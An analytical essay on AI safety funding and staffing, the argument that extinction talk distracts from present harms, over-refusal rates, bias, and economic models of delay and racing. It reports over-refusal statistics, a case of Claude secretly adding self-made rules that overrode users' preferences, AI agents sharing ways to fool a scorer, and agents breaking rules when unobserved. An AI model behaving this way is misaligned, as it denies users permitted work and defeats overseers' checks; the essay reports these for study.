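The review's method partly explains its result. One of its search terms was any word beginning with "robust", which statisticians use for methods that cope with bad data. It also left out most preprints and the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people who fear extinction publish much of their work. The review is good evidence that extinction was a rare subject in peer-reviewed research up to 2023, but it can't show how many people were studying it elsewhere.

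### People

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. The same writer estimated the total for 2022 at 400.

These figures cover organisations that focus on safety or contribute significantly to it, so they miss many academics who study the same problems under another name. They also include some people who work on other things. The writer counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a commenter from the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

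The figures for companies are even less certain. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The site Mentat reports her rough count as 373 people out of more than 11,000 at four companies, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

Six months earlier, the field growth analysis had counted 25 safety staff at OpenAI. OpenAI is unlikely to have increased its safety staff eightfold in half a year, so most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. For instance, an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse questions about pathogens could count as a safety researcher or as someone improving a product.

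### Money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main donors to AI safety. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of each total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave $409 million in 2025 and plans to give $1 billion in 2026. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

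The 2026 total probably overstates funding for AI safety. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for another $250 million, but its programme also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. Some money is also counted twice because donors give to one another's funds.

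Public money is harder to add up. Britain's AISI runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to it. In the United States, two government agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per award for work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain. The biggest unknown is how much the leading AI developers themselves spend on safety.

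For comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The ratio is

$1.85 billion / $725 billion ≈ 0.26 per cent,

or one dollar of donations for every $390 of capital spending. If half of the expected donations go to other causes, appear twice or never arrive, the ratio falls to 0.13 per cent. If companies and governments together spend ten times as much on safety as the donors do, total safety spending would be about $20 billion, or 2.8 per cent. The answer could be wrong by a factor of ten and safety would still be cheap next to the data centres.

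But the ratio compares different kinds of spending. The four companies' data centres also run search engines and store customers' files, and some of their chips run safety experiments. Grants mostly pay for people, who cost much less than data centres. So the ratio shows how much larger the industry is than the charities that worry about it, but not how AI developers divide their own effort. Olson's 3.4 per cent, though rough, is a better guide to that.

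### When is a small share too small?

The counts differ depending on what "safety" means. Published safety research is mostly about making existing systems more reliable, while the donors on Manifund's list care mainly about catastrophe. The claim that extinction dominates AI safety is therefore nearly right for these donors but wrong for the journals.

None of these numbers shows whether chatbots refuse too much, because even a small team can train a model to decline certain requests, and every customer will notice.

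Even an accurate figure for safety's share wouldn't show whether it gets too little, because that depends on how much good extra spending would do. Suppose another billion dollars of research cut the chance of human extinction from 5 per cent to 4.99 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each, which is cheap by almost any standard. A sceptic would reply that the billion would change nothing, either because there is no such danger or because nobody can make a superintelligence safe before knowing how it works. People who disagree about this will disagree about the budget even if they accept every figure above. Most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 wanted safety to have a higher priority, but their answers are opinions on the same question and don't measure what more spending would achieve.

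It is also unclear how much developers give up for the existing share of safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's examples of influential safety research include using human feedback to train language models to follow instructions, which made chatbots much easier to use. A company that cared only about sales would have wanted this technique too. A developer could therefore increase its safety share without giving anything up, by doing more safety research that also improves its products.

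### The distraction argument

The best-known version of the complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, doesn't depend on safety's overall share.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, are two of the most prominent advocates of this view. They co-wrote a critical paper about language models that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", and Gebru left Google in a dispute over it. In reply to the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, they and two co-authors argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and companies that use it. They wanted regulators to deal with the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decisions, likewise wants politicians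 to deal with existing systems and the people who profit from them, and sees speculation about superintelligence as a distraction.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several other versions. Gebru has called the extinction story a diversion tactic by people who invest heavily in AI companies. A 2023 editorial in Nature argued that the story encourages countries to race to develop AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. David Thorstad adds that it helps companies look responsible and helps politicians hide their failure to deal with present problems.

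Swoboda and colleagues turn these complaints into an argument with two premises: talk of existential risk has four effects, and if it has these effects, it distracts from real harm. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect of extinction talk | Swoboda and colleagues' main objection |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear |
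| Executives dominate policy debates and promote self-regulation | Executives have long had this influence in other industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually played risks down |
| Companies steer debate towards future risks | There is little evidence of this, and Google's head publicly called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" |
| Politicians focus on future AI | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

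They also reject the second premise, because attention to one problem need not reduce attention to another. They cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while concern about extinction was rising, and that ethics organisations continued to receive funding. They accept some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data may help with present harms but do nothing about a machine with its own goals. They find the argument largely unsupported.

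Their objection about investment is convincing, since companies had plenty of reasons to invest in AI after ChatGPT that had nothing to do with warnings about extinction. Their objection about executives is weaker. The executives' existing power explains why ministers invited them, but Thorstad complains that warnings about extinction let the executives present themselves as guardians once they were there.

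Some of the political evidence is also out of date. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order on AI because it covered bias, fraud and job losses, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The examples therefore no longer show politicians dealing with both kinds of risk at once. This doesn't prove the distraction argument, because Trump almost certainly wasn't acting out of fear of superintelligence. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's writers, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

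### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument in three online experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Everyone then said how much various risks worried them.

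Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more than extinction did. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The experiments were large enough to reveal a fairly small effect. If each had about 3,600 participants in four equal groups, it would probably have detected a fall of about seven percentage points in a concern that half of people shared, but it could have missed a much smaller one. Worry about extinction doesn't seem to have made the researchers want this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, criticises Hoes for calling existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings, and says any bias she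 had would have favoured the opposite result.

The bigger limitation is that reading a few headlines is very different from reading about extinction for years. Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll gives some idea of the effect of longer exposure. After a summer of news about uncontrolled agents, more Americans still worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. The poll isn't a controlled experiment, and misuse includes future disasters as well as present harms, but it suggests that fear of rogue machines hasn't pushed out other worries.

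Warnings about extinction may not hold people's attention very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings had failed to produce lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and the results supported their view that concern rises when the subject is closer to people's own lives, such as jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote this ten months before Jacob Coxon's resignation, but their main point is about sustained action, and nobody can yet tell whether the interest of September 2026 will last.

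### Budgets and access to government

Critics can accept all these results and still make the distraction argument, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what the public worries about, not what governments spend or which laws they pass. A minister could set up an institute to study superintelligence while voters still worried about fraud. Gebru and AlgorithmWatch are concerned with who gets funding and access to policymakers.

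Critics who think safety gets too much attention have some evidence from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this was reasonable for an international meeting, just as climate summits focus more on global warming than on habitat loss. But a summit also shows officials which experts they might consult afterwards. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) around the time of the summit. When the government renamed it in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That was a loss for anyone who wanted its testers to look for discrimination, although political objections to work on bias may explain the decision better than fear of extinction does.

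The evidence about money is more mixed. Nearly all the donors on Manifund's list are trying to prevent catastrophe, and most of them would be unlikely to fund a group studying unfair loan decisions. But funding one cause takes money from another only if the donor would otherwise have funded that other cause. Coefficient Giving funds about a dozen causes, and it donates its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity. If it gave less to AI safety, the money would be more likely to buy mosquito nets than to pay for research on algorithmic bias.

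Researchers' time is scarcer than donors' money. A doctoral student who accepts a grant to study scheming can't spend the same four years studying how companies screen job applicants. If generous funding draws talented students into research on catastrophe, present harms could get less research even if their funding isn't cut. The rise in safety's share of the conference figures, more than fivefold between 2023 and 2026, is compatible with this. But the figures don't show where the extra researchers came from, and many may have moved from work on making models more capable. A proper test would track what individual researchers worked on before they moved to safety.

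### Measures that serve both concerns

The choice matters less when the same measure helps with both kinds of danger. Interpretability could help an auditor find out why a model turned down a loan application, and help a developer find out whether a model was hiding its aims. Rules that protect employees who report problems can cover both discrimination and dangerous new abilities.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses how outside researchers could get access to AI systems already in use. It suggests that software for monitoring language models is making this more practical, and that researchers will probably need protection from legal liability. With access, they could find a chatbot that gives teenagers harmful advice, or an agent that breaks rules when its inputs suggest no one is checking.

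Some people go further and say that measures against ordinary human failings would make special work on superintelligence unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. It holds that AI can cause a catastrophe only if people are careless, foolish or malicious, and that we already have good reasons to guard against all three. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we need to study catastrophes to know which failings matter most. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, it was obviously careless to leave the agents' sandbox so poorly secured, but few people would have known to look for hundreds of agents sharing messages about how to fool a scorer.

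The overlap is also only partial. Many rules against catastrophe apply only to the largest models, so they would not stop an employer from using a small program to discriminate against the people Gebru and AlgorithmWatch want to protect. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he similarly argued that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. Rules for hiring and lending software, in turn, would not cover a developer testing a far more capable model in its own data centre.

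## What do precautions cost?

Safety research takes up a small part of the AI field's money and staff, but precautions have other drawbacks. A cautious chatbot may refuse to answer harmless questions. An attempt to remove one bias can introduce another. If AI could cure diseases, people may die while developers delay it to make it safer.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal happens because harmless requests can look like dangerous ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program written in Python. A model that has learned to refuse questions about killing may refuse this one because it contains the word "kill".

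Researchers measure needless refusals by writing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and counting how many a model refuses. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) collects 450,000 such prompts, generated to exploit the weak points of particular models, so scores on such tests exaggerate how often ordinary users are refused. A low refusal count is also misleading on its own, because a model that answered everything, including requests for bomb recipes, would get a perfect score.

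Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, therefore measured both kinds of mistake in 21 models that anyone can download. These are four of their results:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

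Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts was almost unrelated to how often it gave unsafe answers (a correlation of −0.03). If developers could only trade helpfulness for caution, the models that refused harmless prompts more often would have given fewer unsafe answers. Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so some models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

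Even when a model distinguishes malicious requests from harmless ones as well as it can, making it more cautious means it refuses more harmless ones. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones.

The models in the table are small and fairly old. Leading commercial models refuse far less, at least in their developers' own tests. In July 2026 Anthropic gave five Claude models harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Without the instructions Anthropic adds in its own app, the models refused between 0.01 per cent (Fable 5) and 0.59 per cent (Sonnet 5) of them. In the app, the range was 0.47 to 1.54 per cent. Anthropic's models from the second half of 2025 had already refused only 0.05 to 0.23 per cent on a similar test. If one request in fifty touches a sensitive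 subject, a refusal rate of 0.47 per cent means about one request in 10,000 gets a needless refusal.

Users can face more obstacles than these figures show, because Anthropic tested the models without the separate filters that monitor real conversations. The filters for Claude Opus 5 let people look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, which some people also have good reasons to search. A security researcher could reasonably find Claude obstructive even if a novelist never noticed a problem. In September Anthropic said its filters for Fable 5.1 would continue to block some harmless uses as a precaution.

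Over-refusal can also be much worse in newer kinds of product. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept audio. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4 per cent. Refusals became less common when the researchers added a written description of the background, which suggests that the models lacked context.

Counting refusals misses cases where a model accepts a task and then does it too cautiously. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports complaints that Claude was sabotaging people's work. The founder of a dating start-up said Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' preferences about skin tone. Anthropic's spokesman Edwin Arbus denied any sabotage and blamed "excessive caution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it has made up during a long task. This could harm a customer more than a refusal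 would, because a refusal is at least obvious.

### Does safety training make models less capable?

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for any loss of ability caused by safety training. The evidence for such a loss is mixed, partly because the same training often teaches a model to be both safe and helpful. When OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 with human feedback in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The versions trained with feedback did slightly worse on some standard language tests, though OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training. For GPT-4, OpenAI reported average exam scores of 73.7 per cent before training with human feedback and 74.0 per cent after.

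Safety training can make a model less capable, and the size of the loss depends on the training method. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that safety training made small reasoning models worse at reasoning, and that training them on short refusals did much more damage than training them on safe answers with the reasoning written out.

Safety training can also make a product more valuable. A bank won't let an AI agent move money if the agent might ignore its limits, however capable it is. But companies get this benefit mainly from preventing failures their customers would notice. Precautions against rarer disasters, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, mostly protect people who aren't customers, so companies have less commercial reason to pay for them.

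### Bias, corrected and uncorrected

In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also drew a woman as pope. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where that made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts.

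Google was trying to correct a real fault in image generators. When Bloomberg's reporters asked Stable Diffusion for thousands of pictures in 2023, women made up about 3 per cent of the judges it depicted, though about a third of American judges are women. An instruction to vary the people in a picture makes sense for "a judge" but not for "a German soldier in 1943".

Many conservatives saw the pictures as evidence that AI companies were putting ideology before accuracy. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, gives them as an example without naming Google. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a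 model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't cover sales to other customers, but it could still affect them, because a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government.

The White House budget office published guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance relies heavily on paperwork. Suppliers must provide their usage policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. If a supplier breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge it for removing the model.

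A rule against deliberate distortion is reasonable, but this one is not neutral because it lists diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma and lists no conservative one. A fairer check would give a model matching requests from both political sides and compare how fully it helps each. Anthropic tests Claude this way with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, but a Claude model grades the responses, so outside testers should repeat the test.

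Leaving bias uncorrected isn't neutral either. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted what each patient would cost, as a proxy for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated the Black patients as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Because the program was supposed to find the sickest people, the correction would have made it both more accurate and fairer.

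Removing a language model's visible bias may leave less visible bias in place. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English, and were more likely to sentence them to death in imaginary trials. Human feedback had taught the models to avoid openly racist statements but had not removed this prejudice. In 2025, however, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that leading models, when asked to screen job applicants under realistic conditions, favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences of up to 12 per cent in interview rates.

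Crude safeguards can also hurt the groups they are supposed to protect. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused about 16 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model refused to answer a user who had said only that they were proud to be Jewish. Another model, Airavata, gave unsafe answers to about 9 per cent of hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and model.

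These findings support complaints about both overcorrection and discrimination. A developer can't tell from how a model draws popes which way it leans in hiring, so each use needs its own test.

### Lives lost to delay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI development at all will lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder".

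He is right that delay can kill. If a treatment would save 100,000 people a year and holding back AI delays it by a year, 100,000 people die who could have been saved. But calling the delay "murder" leaves out the danger it is meant to reduce. It also matters which AI people want to slow down, because a pause on the most capable general models need not stop a hospital from using AI to read scans.

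An essay in the magazine Persuasion argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it, and that banning superintelligence could block the tools humanity needs to survive. It replies to Andrea Miotti, who had called in the same magazine for a treaty to impose such a ban. AI could help design deadly viruses, but it could also help develop vaccines against them, perhaps even a universal one. It might help people deflect an asteroid, limit climate change or prevent famine if supply chains collapse. The essay still calls for government standards and for independent experts to test and approve the most powerful systems.

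Vaccines are the best of these examples, but designing a vaccine is often the quickest part of producing it. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. An engineered virus could spread while factories were still making the vaccine.

The strength of the wider argument depends on how large the other dangers are. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in a million from asteroids and comets, one in a thousand from climate change, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in ten from misaligned AI. On those figures, an AI that removed the first three dangers would lower the risk by about 3.4 percentage points but add 10. If the risk from AI were 1 per cent instead, it would remove more risk than it added. The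 essay would also have to show that only superintelligence could do these jobs, since Miotti's treaty would leave weaker AI available.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones turned this trade-off into a calculation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in recent American history. Each year of using it also carries a chance δ of killing everyone. If g is the growth rate and c is how much each person consumes in a year, people should keep using the AI as long as

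δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming c, and u′(c) is the well-being one extra unit of consumption adds. So v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6.

If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, using the AI costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption and brings growth of 10 per cent, so it is worth using. At a risk of 2 per cent the cost is 12 per cent, and people should switch the AI off at once.

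Even at 1 per cent, they should stop eventually. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so v(c) rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. A person with a higher γ is also more averse to risk.

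With today's consumption set to 1, v(c) is 6 + log c when γ is 1, and it reaches 10 when people are e⁴ (about 55) times as rich as today. When γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57 times today's consumption.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
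| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", so nobody can use these figures to decide when to stop. They do show that two people can agree on every fact about AI and still differ enormously on how much danger to accept. Poorer people should also accept more risk than richer ones, because extra money benefits them more.

Jones then considers a gamble in which people face the danger once, when they adopt the AI, instead of every year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting under three assumptions about the reward.

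| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and lifespans of 200 years instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, because the reward and the danger are then both measured in years of life.

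In AI Impacts' latest survey, half the researchers put the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. A society with a γ of 2 should refuse that risk if AI offers only wealth, but accept it if AI also doubles lifespans. People who agree on the danger can therefore disagree about whether to accept it, depending on whether they believe in AI's medical promise.

In the model, a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but only the first could end humanity. Jones acknowledges that many people would want stricter limits for this reason. He leaves out the option of delaying AI while researchers make it safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of the model by Houlden, explores that option. A correction in August 2025 showed that pausing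 is the best choice in some cases where the original code had missed it.

Jones's figures also suggest that people should pay a lot for safety. American officials value preventing one death at about $10 million, so lowering a person's chance of dying by one percentage point is worth about $100,000, or two and a half years of consumption. In a 2025 paper, Jones concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified under most of the assumptions he considers, even if the benefits to future generations are ignored.

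### Bostrom's risky operation

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, now argues that people alive today have strong reasons to want it fairly soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a great advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die too.

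Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their yearly chance of dying would be about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence extends life only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

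These limits assume that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom accepts that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once, and other versions of his model allow for this. That can lower the limits considerably. For example, someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 should accept a risk of no more than 50 per cent.

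The limits are also based on a choice between launching now and never launching, but people can wait for AI to become safer. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of waiting. Suppose safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. When the risk is 50 per cent, a year's research lowers it by five percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile. After 9.4 years the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, and another year's research would lower it by only about two points. The loss from waiting then roughly equals the gain, because the 2.5 per cent who die would have had an 81 per cent chance of surviving the launch. If research instead halves the risk every year, the best wait is 3.9 years, and the launch is much safer.

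Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, since they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. A company that launched superintelligence would choose for everyone, including people who would rather keep the 40 years they expect to have left. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than healthy young people, who lose less by waiting. But not everyone who stands to gain wants to take the risk. Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

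### Postponed or lost for good

Most people who favour delay reply that delay postpones the benefits of AI, whereas extinction destroys them for ever. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years, a year's delay loses a millionth of that future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

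He would answer that the cure comes too late for anyone who dies during the delay, even if their descendants receive it. About 62 million people die each year, and for each of them the loss is as permanent as extinction would be.

Which answer is better depends largely on whether people who don't yet exist should count. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive now, and he opens the online version by warning that other important factors affect the best timing overall. If future people count even a little, they could outweigh everyone alive because there could be so many of them. People who don't care about distant generations may still want a slower launch, since many parents would give up some of their own chance of a longer life to make their children safer. Bostrom notes, though, that the children might also want to hurry for their parents' sake.

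One of Jones's results looks like an exception, but it depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. When he gave the future much more weight, he found that a society that expected AI to double lifespans and bring unlimited wealth should accept a risk of extinction above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. If people could get the same longer lives after fifty years of safety research, only the generations alive during that time would miss out, and the case for taking such a large risk would disappear.

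The case for developing AI quickly is therefore strongest for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, expects AI to extend life dramatically, and thinks further research will make it only slightly safer. Rejecting any one of these views weakens the case considerably.

### Emergency powers

Fear of AI could do damage even if the danger were real. New Humanist warns that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that the rules can remain after the fear has passed. Peter Thiel was among the first to warn that overregulation driven by fear could do more harm than good. Bostrom also lists the risk that enforcing a pause may require a powerful system of control that pushes society towards totalitarianism. A pause that governments present as brief could also become permanent and deny everyone the benefits of AI.

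How oppressive a rule would be depends on what officials have to watch. Inspectors can find large data centres because they use as much electricity as a city, so limiting them need not affect ordinary people. But the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose also covers research into better algorithms. A researcher can do some of that work on a laptop, and enforcing the ban strictly could mean monitoring what scientists write and say to one another. Policing would also become more intrusive if dangerous models came to run on cheap computers.

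Governments already control dangerous technologies without becoming tyrannies. They inspect nuclear plants, license pilots and restrict access to deadly viruses. But governments often keep security information about nuclear plants secret, which makes it hard for the public to know whether the rules are still necessary.

New Humanist suggests that AI laws should be open to public debate and legal challenge, limited in scope and reversible. The European Union's AI Act meets these criteria fairly well, since elected representatives voted for it and people can complain about how companies apply it. But it has no clause that makes it expire unless lawmakers renew it. Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes without legislation. That matters little while the institutes only give advice, but it would matter much more if they gained the power to block a model's release.

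## How do beliefs about danger change a race between developers?

Precautions put a developer at a greater disadvantage when its rivals take none, because a rival may then finish first. The risk a developer takes therefore depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is and partly on what it expects its rivals to do. A company that fears a catastrophe may still hurry if it expects its rivals to do so.

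### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. The model gives each team a random capability c between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting safety. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

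The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 2, the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams is twice the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

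Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, and that every team chooses the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival to success is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and it is now more likely to cause a disaster if it does, which costs it ε/n. No team has a reason to change when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

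s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

The calculation changes if everyone knows how capable every team is. Say the most capable team has safety s and leads the runner-up by ∆ (delta). The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to s − ∆, which is also its expected result. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader can therefore hold off the challenge by choosing s = ∆/e, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. The smaller its lead, the less safe it has to be to stay ahead.

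When µ is 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does knowing more about how capable the teams are, because a team has a reason to take risks if it learns that it is weak, and to cut corners if it learns that its rival is close.

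Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know every team's skill can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams, a µ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent if teams know every team's skill and 56 per cent if they know only their own. Extra teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

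Real developers reveal a lot about how capable their models are. When OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence relative to people, it said it had published its perplexity scores "despite its competitive sensitivity" to help establish a shared measure of progress. A shared measure could help regulators, but it would also show each company how close its rivals are. In this model of the race, that knowledge usually increases the danger.

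The teams in the model agree on how much danger remains at a given level of safety, but real developers don't. A simpler game shows why this disagreement matters.

### An optimist and a pessimist

Suppose, purely for illustration, that two developers are racing for a prize worth 1, and each chooses to go carefully or fast. If they make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but a fast developer beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. Only a fast winner can cause a catastrophe. This happens with probability q, and both developers, including the winner, then get a payoff of −2.

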